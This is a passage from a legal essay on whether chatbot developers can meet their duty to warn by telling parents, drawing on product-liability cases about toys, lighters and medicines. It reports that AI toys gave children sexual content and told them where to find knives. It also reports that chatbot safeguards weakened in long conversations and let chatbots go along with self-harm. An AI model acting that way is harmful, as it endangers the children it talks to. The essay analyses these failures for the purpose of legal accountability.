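By analogy, a chatbot company might satisfy its duty to warn by telling the district about the dangers of use at home and instructing it to pass the warning on to families. A warning about classroom use would not be enough. Two differences make the analogy less favorable to the company. First, the asbestos makers argued that they were in no position to warn employees, let alone the people who washed their clothes, whereas the chatbot company is in contact with the pupil throughout the night's conversation. Second, the Delaware judges overruled some of their own decisions so that a wife could sue an employer that had failed to warn her, which meant that someone in the chain could be held liable. Public school districts in many states have some immunity from lawsuits, so an injured pupil might not be able to sue the district.

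The company and the district could avoid much of this by switching off the school accounts at the end of each day. That would not help a pupil who opens a personal account with the same chatbot. The district does not control that account, so the company cannot treat the district as an intermediary for it.

### General models inside children's toys

The company that trains a model is often not the one that offers it to children. In the case of an AI toy, a developer supplies a general model to a toy company, which adds its own instructions and filters. A parent then buys the toy, and a child talks to it. Minnis (2025), in *‘Trouble in Toyland’ Sounds Alarm on AI Toys*, quotes a campaigner who describes such toys as stuffed animals or robots with a chatbot like ChatGPT inside.

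The campaigner works for the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation that publishes an annual report on toy safety. For its 2025 report, PIRG tested several AI toys, including Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singaporean company FoloToy. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's conclusion that toy companies had added safeguards, but that these varied in effectiveness and could "break down entirely". One toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers had not mentioned. According to a December 2025 news report, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violations of its rules the day after PIRG published its findings, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. Kumma was soon back on sale, and when PIRG retested it, it no longer explained how to light matches.

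A year later PIRG tested seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two, a panda and a rabbit from different companies, gave sexually explicit answers and told the testers where to find dangerous objects. The $120 panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The filters on both toys became less reliable as the conversations went on. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's stopped selling the toys.

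The developer's natural argument is that it only supplied a part. Under the component parts doctrine, which the court summarised in *Webb*, the maker of a sound component is not liable for a defective finished product unless it helped integrate the component and that integration caused the defect. Component makers cannot be expected to monitor everything their customers make. A similar rule protects suppliers of raw materials. A company that sold silicone compounds to a maker of breast implants had no duty to warn the patients, because the material was not inherently dangerous, the buyer was sophisticated, manufacturing had substantially changed the material, and the supplier had a limited role in the finished product.

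A model in a teddy bear meets these conditions less well than silicone does. A start-up that makes toys may know little about AI, and although it writes instructions for the model, the model still produces the words the child hears. Most importantly, the developer's role need not end at the sale. OpenAI could suspend FoloToy within a day, whereas a silicone supplier cannot stop a buyer from using silicone it has already delivered. The raw-material comparison works better for an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the developer's involvement. Its developer may not know that the toy exists. But it also knows nothing about the toy company, and comment n discourages suppliers from relying on buyers they know nothing about when the danger is grave.

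On the reasoning in *Webb*, a developer would need to tell a toy company about specific weaknesses before relying on its safeguards. A toy maker may know that chatbots sometimes say unsuitable things without knowing that filters can weaken in long conversations, just as Johns-Manville knew about asbestos but perhaps not about crocidolite. The developer should probably also see test results before the toy goes on sale and keep checking afterwards, because toy companies have a commercial reason not to publicize these problems. A developer might have been able to plead ignorance before PIRG's first results in November 2025, but any developer that supplies toy makers without checking their safeguards has since had public notice that those safeguards can fail.

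Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result in *Webb* but objected to letting a supplier stay silent merely because its buyer should have known of the danger. Each company in the supply chain could then make the same assumption about the next, without anyone giving a warning. With an AI toy, the developer might assume that the toy company understands chatbots, and the toy company might assume that parents have read about them in the news. The Chief Justice also suspected that information technology had made it easier for suppliers to find and warn the people at risk. A developer that processes the child's conversations is far better placed to do so than an asbestos broker was in the 1970s.

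The parent is the last adult between the developer and the child, and a three-year-old could not understand a warning, so only the parent could act on one. A toy that speaks aloud in the living room is also easier to supervise than a chatbot on a phone. But the filters may work better during a parent's ten-minute trial than they do later, and PIRG found that some of the toys had few parental controls, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), a review of three popular models by a nonprofit that studies children's technology, rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". It advised parents of children under five to avoid AI toys, and parents of children aged 6 to 13 to use "extreme caution" in deciding whether to buy one, according to Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). This advice is about whether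 to buy a toy, and a parent who already has one may have no way to make it safer.

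## What a warning to parents has had to say

When a household product injures a baby, the maker's duty to warn means telling the adults in the house. Makers lost three cases about young children in which they argued either that they had told the parents enough or that telling them more would have made no difference.

### Furniture polish, baby oil and ibuprofen

In November 1959 Linda Spruill was polishing furniture in her fourteen-month-old son's bedroom when she went next door for four or five minutes. She left the polish on a bureau, out of his reach, but he pulled the cloth underneath it into his crib, along with the bottle. He drank a little and died two days later of chemical pneumonia. The maker's chemists testified that one teaspoonful would kill a small child.

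The top of the label had a warning, in red capitals an eighth of an inch high, that the polish was combustible. The warning about swallowing it came after the directions, in letters a quarter of that height: "Contains refined petroleum distillates. May be harmful if swallowed, especially by children." Spruill had read the fire warning but skipped the directions because she already knew how to use furniture polish.

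In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway, Incorporated* (1962), the Fourth Circuit rejected a polish maker's argument that someone who had not read the label could not complain about its wording. The court held that a warning's form must catch a reasonable person's attention and its content must convey "the nature and extent of the danger". The jury could find that this label failed on both counts. The words "may be harmful" suggested that harm was only possible, when the medical evidence was that it was inevitable, and nothing on the label indicated that a very small amount could kill a child. The maker knew of at least 32 earlier cases of pneumonia from drinking the polish, ten of them fatal.

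The jury awarded $20,000 to the boy's father and two sisters. It gave his mother nothing, apparently because it thought she had been careless too, but her carelessness did not excuse the maker. The judges accepted that an adequate warning would have shifted the risk from the maker to the user, which is the principle an AI developer needs. They also thought these children's only protection was their parents' caution. That is less true with a chatbot, because its developer can still influence what happens after the product reaches the home.

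The second case, *Ayers v. Johnson & Johnson Baby Products Co* (1991), involved a product with no warning. David Ayers was fifteen months old when he found baby oil in his teenage sister's purse, in an unmarked container she had filled. His mother saw him start to drink it and shouted, and he gasped and inhaled some. She checked the original bottle, found no warning, and went to work thinking that the worst he could get was diarrhoea. The oil had spread through his lungs, and during treatment he suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. A jury awarded David $2 million and his parents $500,000. The trial judge overturned the verdict, but an appeals court reinstated it, and the Washington Supreme Court upheld that decision.

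That lower court, the Court of Appeals of Washington, noted in its own *Ayers* decision (1990) that the bottle described the oil as "pure and gentle" and suggested using it on a baby's scalp. An expert on how people respond to products testified that this was almost the opposite of a warning, because it confirmed parents' belief that they had nothing to worry about.

In the third case the parents read the label carefully. Samantha Reckis was seven when her father gave her two doses of Children's Motrin, a brand of ibuprofen, for a fever. The next morning she had a rash, and he gave her a third dose. Her paediatrician diagnosed measles and recommended more Motrin. Her mother read the label and gave her a fourth dose, and a hospital later gave her a fifth. Samantha had toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare disease in which the top layer of skin dies. It affected about 95 per cent of her body and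 permanently damaged her eyes and lungs. In *Reckis v. Johnson & Johnson* (2015), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld awards of $50 million to Samantha and $6.5 million to each of her parents.

The label listed hives, facial swelling, wheezing and shock as signs of a severe allergic reaction. It did not mention a rash, or that one might lead to a life-threatening disease. It did include an instruction to stop using the medicine and ask a doctor if new symptoms appeared. The Reckises asked a doctor, but the doctor did not recognise the rash either, and an instruction to seek help is much less useful when nobody knows which symptoms matter.

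The company argued that federal regulators had already rejected the warning the family wanted. In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration had declined to put the disease's name on the label because most consumers would not recognise it. But it had asked makers to list skin reddening, rash and blisters, and to tell people to stop using the drug and get medical help right away if an allergic reaction occurred. The Massachusetts judges held that federal law barred any claim about the missing name, but not the claim that the label failed to connect a rash with a deadly disease. A parent would likewise understand the danger from a warning that a chatbot may agree with a child's plan to hurt herself, but would learn little from a warning that it may be "sycophantic".

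These decisions suggest that a warning to a parent should state the particular harm, how bad it could be, and what to do when the first signs appear. No court set this out as a test, and not every warning needs all three parts. Emergency instructions would not have helped David Ayers, for example, because doctors had no way to get the oil out of his lungs.

A warning also has to reach the parent in time for a decision. Samantha's parents made a new decision with each dose, with the bottle in front of them. In the Ayers case, David's mother made the important decisions well before the accident, when she chose where to keep the oil and what to tell her daughters about it. A label can influence both kinds of decision because it stays on the product, but an email the parent read four months earlier probably won't influence either.

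### Would this parent have acted differently?

A family that proves a warning was inadequate still has to prove that a better one would have prevented the harm. The Ayers family could not argue that a warning would have got David to hospital sooner, so their case depended on where they would have kept the oil if they had been warned.

Cheryl Ayers, David's mother, testified that she read labels and stored products accordingly. She kept bathroom cleansers and other dangerous products on high shelves, but kept the baby oil on a dresser in the babies' room. She had told her older daughters to keep dangerous things away from the twins. The daughter who left her purse on the floor thought it was "no big deal", because she didn't know that anything in it could hurt the twins. This was better evidence than a parent's statement, after an accident, that a warning would have changed what they did,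 because it described how the family already handled products they knew to be dangerous.

The Reckises' evidence was more direct. Samantha's father testified that he would not have given her the third dose if the label had connected a rash with a life-threatening disease. Her mother testified that she would not have given her the fourth if the label had mentioned a rash. The father also said he would have stopped if the label had named the disease, but the judges doubted that the jury believed this, since he had never heard of the disease.

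An earlier Washington case shows how a parent's existing knowledge can defeat the claim. Two boys of about nine rode a Honda mini-trail bike past three stop signs and into a truck. According to Quimbee's *Baughn v. Honda Motor Company*, both fathers had told their sons not to ride in the street, and one had already taken a bike away for it. The state's highest court held in 1986 that Honda's warnings were adequate, according to PastPaperHero's *Baughn v. Honda Motor Co*. In the baby oil case, the Court of Appeals of Washington added that a father who already knew of the danger, and had warned his son about it, could only speculate that a stronger warning would have stopped him from buying the bike. A mother who had read about chatbots and self-harm, and had discussed them with her daughter, might face the same objection.

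Some states make causation easier to prove through the heeding presumption, which Judge Wisdom applied in Anita Reyes's polio vaccine case. A comment to section 402A of the second Restatement lets a seller that has given a proper warning assume that people will read and heed it. Courts in Texas and some other states also apply this assumption in the claimant's favor, presuming that people would have heeded an adequate warning if the maker had given one.

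In a chatbot case, the presumption would mean that a father did not have to prove he would have read and followed the warning. The developer could try to rebut it with evidence that he had ignored similar messages about other apps. Even if that failed, the family would still have to show that following the warning would have protected the child. If the best available advice was to watch for worrying conversations, and the father had no way to see them, following it might have achieved very little.

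### When the child has to understand the danger

Older children use many products without an adult, so a warning to the parent may not reach the person who has to act on it. In 1967 Joseph Alfono, aged 11, bought two ten-cent slingshots and gave one to his friend Royal Moning, who was 12. A pellet from Joseph's slingshot blinded Royal in one eye. Royal argued that it was negligent to market slingshots directly to children. In *Moning v. Alfono* (1977), a divided Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a jury should decide that question. It ordered a new trial and did not award damages.

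The majority's reasoning somewhat supports a developer that relies on parents. If companies sold slingshots only to adults, an adult who knew the child could judge whether he was mature enough to have one, and would take responsibility for that choice. This argument works only when the child has to get the product through an adult. A developer that lets a thirteen-year-old open an account alone is in much the same position as the shop that sold Joseph his slingshots.

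The majority also doubted that understanding a danger is enough to protect a child, since a boy who knows exactly what a slingshot can do may still misuse it out of "sheer bravado". The dissenters thought any limit on selling slingshots to children should come from the legislature. The decision may carry less weight now. An article from the State Bar of Michigan reports that the decision's broad view of duty seemed unrecognisable to lawyers who came of age in the 2000s and 2010s.

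The danger in the next case was much harder to see. In 2000, eleven-year-old Nicholas Porritt took an air rifle from his family's gun cabinet without permission. By his account, he shook it, looked for a pellet, pumped it and fired at the floor, and only air came out. Later he pointed it at his ten-year-old friend Aaron Swix, and it went off. Aaron lost almost all the sight in his left eye. Aaron's family alleged that a pellet could lodge inside the rifle and make it seem empty. The trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the dangers of pointing a gun at someone were obvious.

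The Sixth Circuit, in *Swix v. Daisy Manufacturing Co., Inc.* (2004), reinstated the case without deciding who should win. If the typical user was a child, as the family alleged, the question was what a reasonable child would recognise. The family's expert cited a study, commissioned by the maker in 1975, which found that the median age of buyers of this line of guns was twelve. The maker replied that it intended children to use the rifle under direct adult supervision, and Nicholas's grandfather had the same rule. The judges thought the expectation of supervision might support an argument about shared fault, but did not turn a child's product into an adult's. They also thought it foreseeable that a twelve-year-old would sometimes use the rifle alone, or that a supervising adult would be too slow to stop a split-second decision.

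Most children know that an air rifle can injure an eye, but they may not know that it can fire after seeming to be empty. Similarly, a parent or child may know that chatbots make mistakes but not that a chatbot that has been sympathetic for weeks may give dangerous advice. A warning about the familiar danger does not protect either of them from the hidden one.

The case of Leesa Bunch, the eleven-year-old paralysed when she dived into a shallow pool, included expert evidence on how to warn a child. The pool's owner remembered small stickers with the words "caution", "no diving" and "shallow water", although other witnesses disagreed about what was there. Leesa knew she wasn't supposed to dive. She told the jury she thought the owner was "just being a mom", and that mothers say no all the time. She had been practising racing dives after watching the Olympics, and said she had no idea a dive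 could paralyse her.

One of Leesa's experts told the jury that an effective warning must get attention, state a rule and, most importantly, state the consequence of breaking it. Another had studied the claims records of Coleco, a pool company that the defendant later bought. For ten years, Coleco received between two and ten claims a year for spinal injuries from diving. After it began warning that diving could cause paralysis, it received none over the next three years. The records fit Leesa's account of why she ignored the rule, but they don't prove that the new labels worked, because three years is a short period and some people sue long after an accident. The California Court of Appeal rejected the defendant's argument that the danger was obvious as a matter of law to an eleven-year-old.

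The maker's quality manager said a survey had found that 95 per cent of pool owners attached its stickers, but he could not produce any records of the survey. He admitted that the system had failed at this pool. According to the California Court of Appeal, he also admitted that children were the pools' ordinary users and that a liner was unsafe without warnings children could readily understand. A chatbot developer that expects teenagers to use its product would struggle to explain why it warned only their parents.

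### What Google told parents about Gemini

In April 2025 Google emailed parents who use Family Link, its parental control service, to say that children under 13 would soon be able to use its Gemini chatbot. Engadget's *Kids under 13 will soon get supervised access to Google Gemini* reports that the email suggested using it to ask questions, get homework help and make up stories. Google cautioned that "Gemini can make mistakes" and asked parents to help their children think critically about its answers. It also asked parents to remind them that Gemini is not human and cannot think for itself or feel emotions, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025). TechYes' *Google is going to let kids use its Gemini AI* quotes Google's further warning that children "may encounter content you don't want them to see".

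The reminder that Gemini isn't human is the best part of this notice because it addresses a real source of confusion and gives parents something specific to tell a child. The line about content is much weaker. Like "may be harmful if swallowed", it is too vague, and a parent can't tell whether it refers to a swear word in a story or to instructions for self-harm. It also describes Gemini as something a child looks at, when the more serious danger may be a long conversation with it. In the passages that journalists quoted, Google did not name self-harm, sexual conversation or emotional dependence, or tell parents which changes in a child should worry them.

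Reassurance can weaken a warning further. A Google spokesperson told *The New York Times* that safeguards would prevent Gemini from giving children unsafe content. A parent who had read both statements might reasonably think the unwelcome content would be fairly mild. The expert witness in the baby oil case made a similar point about the words "pure and gentle".

The timing of the email also drew criticism. In May 2025 the advocacy groups EPIC and Fairplay wrote to the Federal Trade Commission that Google appeared to be violating the notice and consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law. Their *Letter to FTC re Google Gemini* (2025) objected to the email, which told parents that Gemini would "soon be available for your children". A company can satisfy a privacy statute and still give an inadequate safety warning, but both kinds of notice are most useful before the child starts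 using the product.

Google's *Manage your child's access to Gemini Apps* now tells parents that they must enable access before a supervised child under 13 can use the chatbot, and that they will get an email when the child first activates it. Enabling access is a natural point for a specific warning, because the parent has to make a decision and act on it. The later email might still prompt the parent to talk with the child that evening.

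Parents can also check an app store's age rating in time, before they install the app. But a rating such as "13+" is only a judgment about age. It doesn't describe any harm or what the parent of a fourteen-year-old should look for. Under the reasoning in the furniture polish case, it would be a very poor substitute for a warning.

### A risk that changes with the conversation and the model

The ibuprofen case suggests that a developer can warn parents about some dangers even if it cannot predict a particular conversation. Nobody could have predicted that Samantha would react badly, but the maker could have described the first signs of a reaction. A developer could likewise tell parents that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations, as the filters on some AI toys did when consumer groups tested them. It could say that the chatbot may then go along with talk of self-harm, that this could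 contribute to a child's death, and that a parent who finds such a conversation should stop the child's use and get help.

Samantha's father could see her rash, though, while the first sign of a dangerous conversation may be in the conversation itself. A general notice can explain the danger to parents but can't alert them when it arises.

Model updates complicate the timing of a warning. Under the Washington statute in the baby oil case, courts judged a warning as of the time of manufacture and applied a separate negligence standard if the maker learned of a risk after the sale. Those dates are easy to establish for a bottle of oil, but a chatbot may behave differently after an update while the child's account looks the same. A court could treat each update as a new product that needs its own accurate warning, or treat the chatbot as one continuing product whose developer must warn about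 risks it discovers later. Under either approach, an email about last year's model would be weak evidence that the parent understood the current one.

Sending a new warning with every update would probably make things worse. A dissenting judge on the Washington Court of Appeals pointed out that Johnson & Johnson had sold more than 500 million bottles of baby oil since 1932 without one report of a child inhaling it. He quoted an article by Aaron Twerski and other scholars, who argued that warnings must be selective to be effective. If makers warn about every remote risk, some people will give up useful products and others will stop reading warnings. The majority thought the seriousness of the injury outweighed the small cost of a label, and Washington's highest court let the verdict stand.

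The dissenter's concern is stronger for chatbots than for baby oil, because a developer might update its model many times a year. To address this, the developer could keep one short, prominent warning about the gravest risks and write to parents again only when an update changes those risks. For a danger that arises in a particular conversation, an alert sent during that conversation is the closest equivalent to a label that Samantha's father could have read before the third dose. The developer can send that alert only if its system detects the danger, in which case the system could also change how the chatbot replies.

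## When a warning to parents does not replace a safer design

A developer that could change how its chatbot replies may prefer to warn parents, because a warning costs less and leaves the product as it is. Most American courts now hold that a good warning doesn't excuse a company that could have made its product safer, but some companies have still won when a parent left something dangerous within a child's reach despite clear warnings.

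### Two rules about warnings and design

The maker's best authority is comment j to section 402A of the second Restatement. Its first half, which lets a seller assume that people will heed a warning, is the source of the heeding presumption. Under its second half, a product that carries a warning and is "safe for use if it is followed" is not defective. By this rule, a chatbot that was safe only while a parent sat beside the child would not be defective if the developer had told parents to sit there.

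The Texas Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim when the tyre exploded. A prominent label warned against this, with a picture of a worker flying through the air. Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he thought the sizes matched, and his employer had not given him a working mounting machine. He argued that the tyre needed a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that grips the rim, and did not challenge the label. Goodrich's competitors had used such a bead for years, and Goodrich adopted it the year after it made his tyre. The jury found the tyre defective and set the family's losses at $5.5 million, and the court upheld the finding of a defect.

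They preferred comment l of section 2 in the third Restatement, under which a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, and may not rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Users may never see the warning, may not be paying attention, or may not care enough to follow it. The drafters gave the example of a worker who slips while jumping onto the back of a garbage truck and loses his foot in the compactor. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. No warning could have stopped him from slipping, but a guard might have saved his foot.

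The reasoning in comment l is even stronger when the warning goes to a parent. Martinez could at least read the label on the tyre that hurt him, whereas a child depends on the parent to read the warning, remember it and be in the room when the danger arises.

Under comment l, an adequate warning will normally be enough if no safer design is reasonable. If a safer design exists, the jury weighs the warning along with the other evidence. The dissenting judges in Texas would have held that Goodrich's label made the tyre reasonably safe as a matter of law, and pointed out that people had reported few accidents with labelled tyres. The majority thought this might persuade many juries but could not decide the case by itself. A developer that warned parents well could therefore use the warning as evidence at trial, but probably couldn't get a design claim dismissed because of it.

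European law is moving in the same direction. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) reports that it covers stand-alone software and AI systems, so European claimants will have less need to argue about whether a chatbot is a product. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* explains that AI providers count as manufacturers, and that a warning cannot make an "otherwise defective" product safe. A product is judged by the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

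The word "otherwise" lets a developer argue that a frank warning changes what the public is entitled to expect, so the chatbot was never defective. But the standard concerns the public at large, and an email one father read has little bearing on how safe the public may expect a children's product to be.

### A gun and three lighters

In March 1999 Clifton Garris bought a Ruger pistol. It came with a lock box, a padlock and a manual with instructions in red letters to store guns unloaded and away from children. He turned down a free safety course. He kept the pistol under his mattress and the loaded magazine on a bookshelf in the same room. That June his three-year-old son Jordan, who had learned from television how to load a gun, found both, shot himself in the head and died two days later.

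Jordan's mother, Melissa Halliday, sued the maker. She dropped her complaint about the warnings and argued that nobody should sell a gun that a three-year-old could fire. She said the industry had developed a childproof grip in the 1880s, and cited government figures showing that 1,641 children under ten had died in handgun accidents between 1979 and 1996. In *Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Co., Inc.* (2002), the Supreme Court of Maryland ruled for the maker without a trial.

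The judges blamed the death on the father's carelessness, but their legal reasoning did not depend on that. Maryland judged a product by what an ordinary buyer would expect, and an ordinary buyer expects a gun to fire when someone pulls the trigger. The state used the risk-utility test only when a product had malfunctioned, and this pistol had worked as designed, so the court never weighed the benefits of a child-resistant pistol against its drawbacks. The court was also reluctant to step in because the state legislature had repeatedly debated the question. Bills to require child-resistant handguns had failed in four successive years, and a 2000 law required locks on handguns sold in future.

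The parents in the cigarette lighter cases knew the danger too. Early one morning in October 1985, three-year-old Kenneth Hempstead took a BIC lighter from his stepfather's trouser pocket and set fire to the bedding of his eleven-month-old stepbrother, Zachary Griggs, who was badly hurt. Zachary's mother had seen BIC's warning to keep lighters away from children, and Kenneth's parents had disciplined him after two recent attempts to light matches or a lighter.

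In *Griggs v. Bic Corporation* (1992), a federal appeal under Pennsylvania law, the Third Circuit rejected a family's strict liability claim because products had to be safe only for their intended users, and BIC did not intend its lighters for toddlers. But the court let the negligence claim continue, because a careful company considers everyone it can foresee being hurt. For the purposes of its motion, BIC had conceded that it could foresee children playing with lighters and could have made a child-resistant one. The court predicted that, on those facts, Pennsylvania would require the safer design if it was economically feasible.

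The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reached the same result in *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003). Two-year-old Jerome Campbell had pulled his mother's purse off the top of the refrigerator, found a lighter and started a fire that killed him, his mother and another of her children. The strict liability claim failed because a child was not the lighter's intended user, but the negligence claim survived. Chief Justice Cappy saw no evidence that a lighter was more useful without a child-resistant device. A partial dissent called the duty an unreasonable burden on industry, since no statute or regulation had required the device. Justice Saylor agreed with the result but wanted Pennsylvania to adopt the third Restatement's approach. He thought it artificial to separate negligence and strict liability so strictly, because calling a design unreasonable also criticises whoever chose it.

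Illinois allowed both kinds of claim. Susan Calles said she kept her Aim N Flame, a utility lighter with a trigger, on the top shelf of a kitchen cabinet. One night in 1998 she went out, leaving her three-year-old twins in bed and their eleven-year-old sister watching television. One twin started a fire with the lighter, and the other, Jillian, died three weeks later. In *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corporation* (2007), the state's highest court held that the lighter had met an ordinary adult's expectations, because any adult would expect that a child could start a fire with it. In Maryland that would have ended the strict liability claim. But Illinois also lets claimants use the risk-utility test, and the judges thought reasonable people could disagree about the result of that test.

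They also described a manufacturer's duty to design reasonably safe products as "nondelegable", meaning the maker cannot pass it to anyone else. The Illinois Supreme Court later confirmed in *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011) that risk-utility balancing also applies to negligence claims, and that compliance with industry standards is relevant but not decisive. No jury decided the Calles case. The family's law firm, Corboy & Demetrio (2010), reports that the lighter's maker and the hospital that treated Jillian paid settlements totalling $3.5 million.

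The results differed because of the test of defect and the kind of claim, not because Garris was more careless than Calles. On the Maryland court's reasoning, Halliday would probably have lost even if Garris had hidden the magazine well, because the gun would still have worked as buyers expected. A test based on buyers' expectations favours the maker of a product that everyone knows is dangerous, however easily the maker could have made it safer. Many families in cases about lighters lost for similar reasons. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire listed several decisions in which courts using that test found no duty to make adult products child-resistant.

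Those decisions are little help to a developer that accepts young users. A company that lets thirteen-year-olds open accounts, or supplies a model for a talking teddy bear, can't easily say that children are not intended users. The intended-user limit might help a company that restricts its service to adults but finds a child using it anyway. Even then, it would not defeat a negligence claim, and its basis in Pennsylvania is now doubtful. The state's highest court has overruled the 1978 decision from which judges derived it, according to the legal publication Counterpoint (2021).

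The expectations test may also work against a chatbot company. Everyone knows that lighters make flames, but few parents expect a homework helper to go along with a plan for self-harm. A frank warning could lower parents' expectations. It would help the company less if the typical user was a child, as the family in the air rifle case alleged about the rifle, because a warning that only the parent has read doesn't change what the child expects.

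Even in Maryland, a developer could not defeat a design claim by showing that it had a duty to warn only the parent. In *Quinn v. Ge* (2026), an asbestos case, the Supreme Court of Maryland held that its decisions about whom a manufacturer must warn do not add a similar requirement to strict liability claims for defective design.

### Weighing the fires against the cost of a safer lighter

Courts applying the risk-utility test often use a list of seven factors that law professor John Wade published in 1973. Four concern the product: how useful it is, how dangerous it is, whether a safer substitute exists, and whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive. Another is whether the maker could spread the cost of injuries through its prices or insurance. The remaining two are whether users could avoid the danger by taking care, and whether they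 knew about it, including from a warning. A parent's role therefore bears on only some of the factors. In the Calles case, the danger favoured the family, while the lighter's usefulness and the mother's knowledge favoured the maker. The judges could not tell from the evidence whether a safer design had been feasible.

Figures from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that regulates household products, show how the balancing can work. As the Third Circuit reported in the Griggs case, the Commission estimated that house fires started by children playing with lighters killed 120 people and injured at least 750 in an average year between 1980 and 1985. It put the annual cost of these fires at $300 million to $375 million, or 60 to 75 cents for every lighter sold, when the average lighter cost less than a dollar.

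*Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corporation* contains two estimates of the cost of a child-resistant device. The Commission expected a device to add about 40 cents to the cost of a utility lighter, while a 1996 internal company memo reportedly put the increase at 3 cents. Both estimates are for a different type of lighter and a later decade than the fire figures, so combining them gives only a rough illustration.

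Suppose the device would have prevented half the harm. At the lower estimate of 60 cents, it would have saved 30 cents per lighter. That is ten times its cost if it cost 3 cents, and a maker could hardly justify leaving it out. If it cost 40 cents, it would have cost more than it saved. To find the point at which a device pays for itself, divide its cost by the harm per lighter:

| Harm per lighter sold | Share of harm a 3-cent device must prevent | Share of harm a 40-cent device must prevent |
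|---|---|---|
| 75 cents | 4 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 60 cents | 5 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 40 cents | 7.5 per cent | 100 per cent |

The 60-cent figure already reflects parents' caution. Most adults presumably tried to keep lighters away from children, and the Commission counted the fires that happened anyway. A maker that subtracts more because parents should have been careful counts their caution twice. A new warning reduces the figure only if it makes parents more careful than they already were.

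If a better warning prevented a third of the harm, as in the last row of the table, the 3-cent device would still be well worth adding, but the 40-cent device would have to prevent every remaining fire just to break even. A good warning may therefore excuse a maker from an expensive design change, but it does very little to excuse leaving out a cheap one.

No court requires a jury to do this sum, and it leaves out some drawbacks of the safer design. The Commission required child-resistant devices on cigarette lighters from 1994, but at first exempted utility lighters because it feared that a device that reset after each failed attempt would let gas build up and flash. It required them on utility lighters from 1999. These devices don't make a lighter childproof. In *BIC Pen Corporation v. Carter*, a lawyer for BIC told the Texas Supreme Court that a significant percentage of children under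 five could be expected to work a child-resistant lighter. Parents still had to keep lighters out of reach, but the law no longer relied on them alone.

### Small parts in toys

American law requires toys for children under three to be larger than a minimum size, because young children can choke on small parts. A warning label does not excuse a toy that is too small. For older children, the law allows small parts if the toy has a warning label.

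Complying with the size rule may not protect the maker from a lawsuit. Matthew Metzgar was fifteen months old when he choked to death on a wooden Playskool block. His father had left him in his playpen for five minutes. The block had narrowly passed the size test, and the box listed an age range of 1½ to 5 but did not mention choking. Playskool had sold the block for about twenty years without a complaint of this kind. In *Metzgar v. Playskool Inc.* (1994), the Third Circuit reinstated the family's claims. The majority thought a slight change to the block could have almost eliminated the danger without making the block less useful.

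Judge Scirica would have dismissed the negligent design claim because the risk was extremely low, and he worried that anyone who sold marbles could face the same claim. Judge Becker thought this argument was strong but joined the majority. He added that if it was unreasonable to expect an adult to watch a child constantly during play, a warning to use the blocks only under adult supervision would be legally inadequate.

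That argument applies even more strongly to a chatbot. Matthew's father was away for five minutes, whereas a teenager may talk to a chatbot for hours in a bedroom. A developer that tells parents to supervise every conversation knows that most of them will not do it.

The age rule is harder to apply to chatbots. Small parts become less dangerous as children stop putting things in their mouths, but some chatbot risks may increase with age, because a fifteen-year-old is more likely than a six-year-old to use a chatbot privately and to discuss self-harm with it. A developer therefore can't assume that a label is enough for older children.

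### Why a chatbot is harder to make child-resistant

The comparison with lighters has limits, because no single part of a chatbot corresponds to a lighter's child-resistant device. That device only has to prevent a small child from making a flame, while a chatbot can give a harmful answer in many ways. A change that prevents one may leave others, or may stop working late in a long conversation.

A design claim can be hard to prove. Texas law, for example, requires a claimant to show that a feasible alternative would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. A family would have to identify a specific change, such as training the model to stop encouraging a user who describes a plan for self-harm, and show that it would probably have helped. If the developer had kept the old model, an expert might be able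 to run the child's messages through both that model and a version with the change. The replies would vary, so the expert would have to repeat the test many times, and nobody could be sure how the child would have responded to a different reply.

Restrictions can also remove something valuable. A child-resistant lighter still lights a candle, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide can't help a pupil write about *Romeo and Juliet* or tell a frightened teenager what to say to a suicidal friend. In the tyre case, the Texas Supreme Court agreed that a maker should not be liable for rejecting an alternative design that would create an equal or greater risk in other circumstances. A developer could fairly cite that principle against blanket refusals, because some children might lose the only conversation in which they had mentioned their distress. The argument is much weaker if the chatbot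 only has to withhold methods and urge the child to contact someone who can help. It can keep talking to the child, so very little useful speech is lost.

The interests of adults who use the same chatbot also count. Rita Emeterio bought disposable lighters for her bar, choosing ones that weren't child-resistant. Her five-year-old granddaughter took one from a purse on the top shelf of a closet and started a fire that severely burned the girl's two-year-old brother. In *Hernandez Ex Rel. Emeterio v. Tokai Corp* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that a lighter meant only for adults could still be defective, but that a jury had to measure its usefulness by what adults wanted from it. The maker said, for example, that people with weak hands might be unable to use the child-resistant kind. Justice Hecht warned against holding everyone else "hostage to the lowest common denominator", since no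 one expects makers to childproof hammers or ladders.

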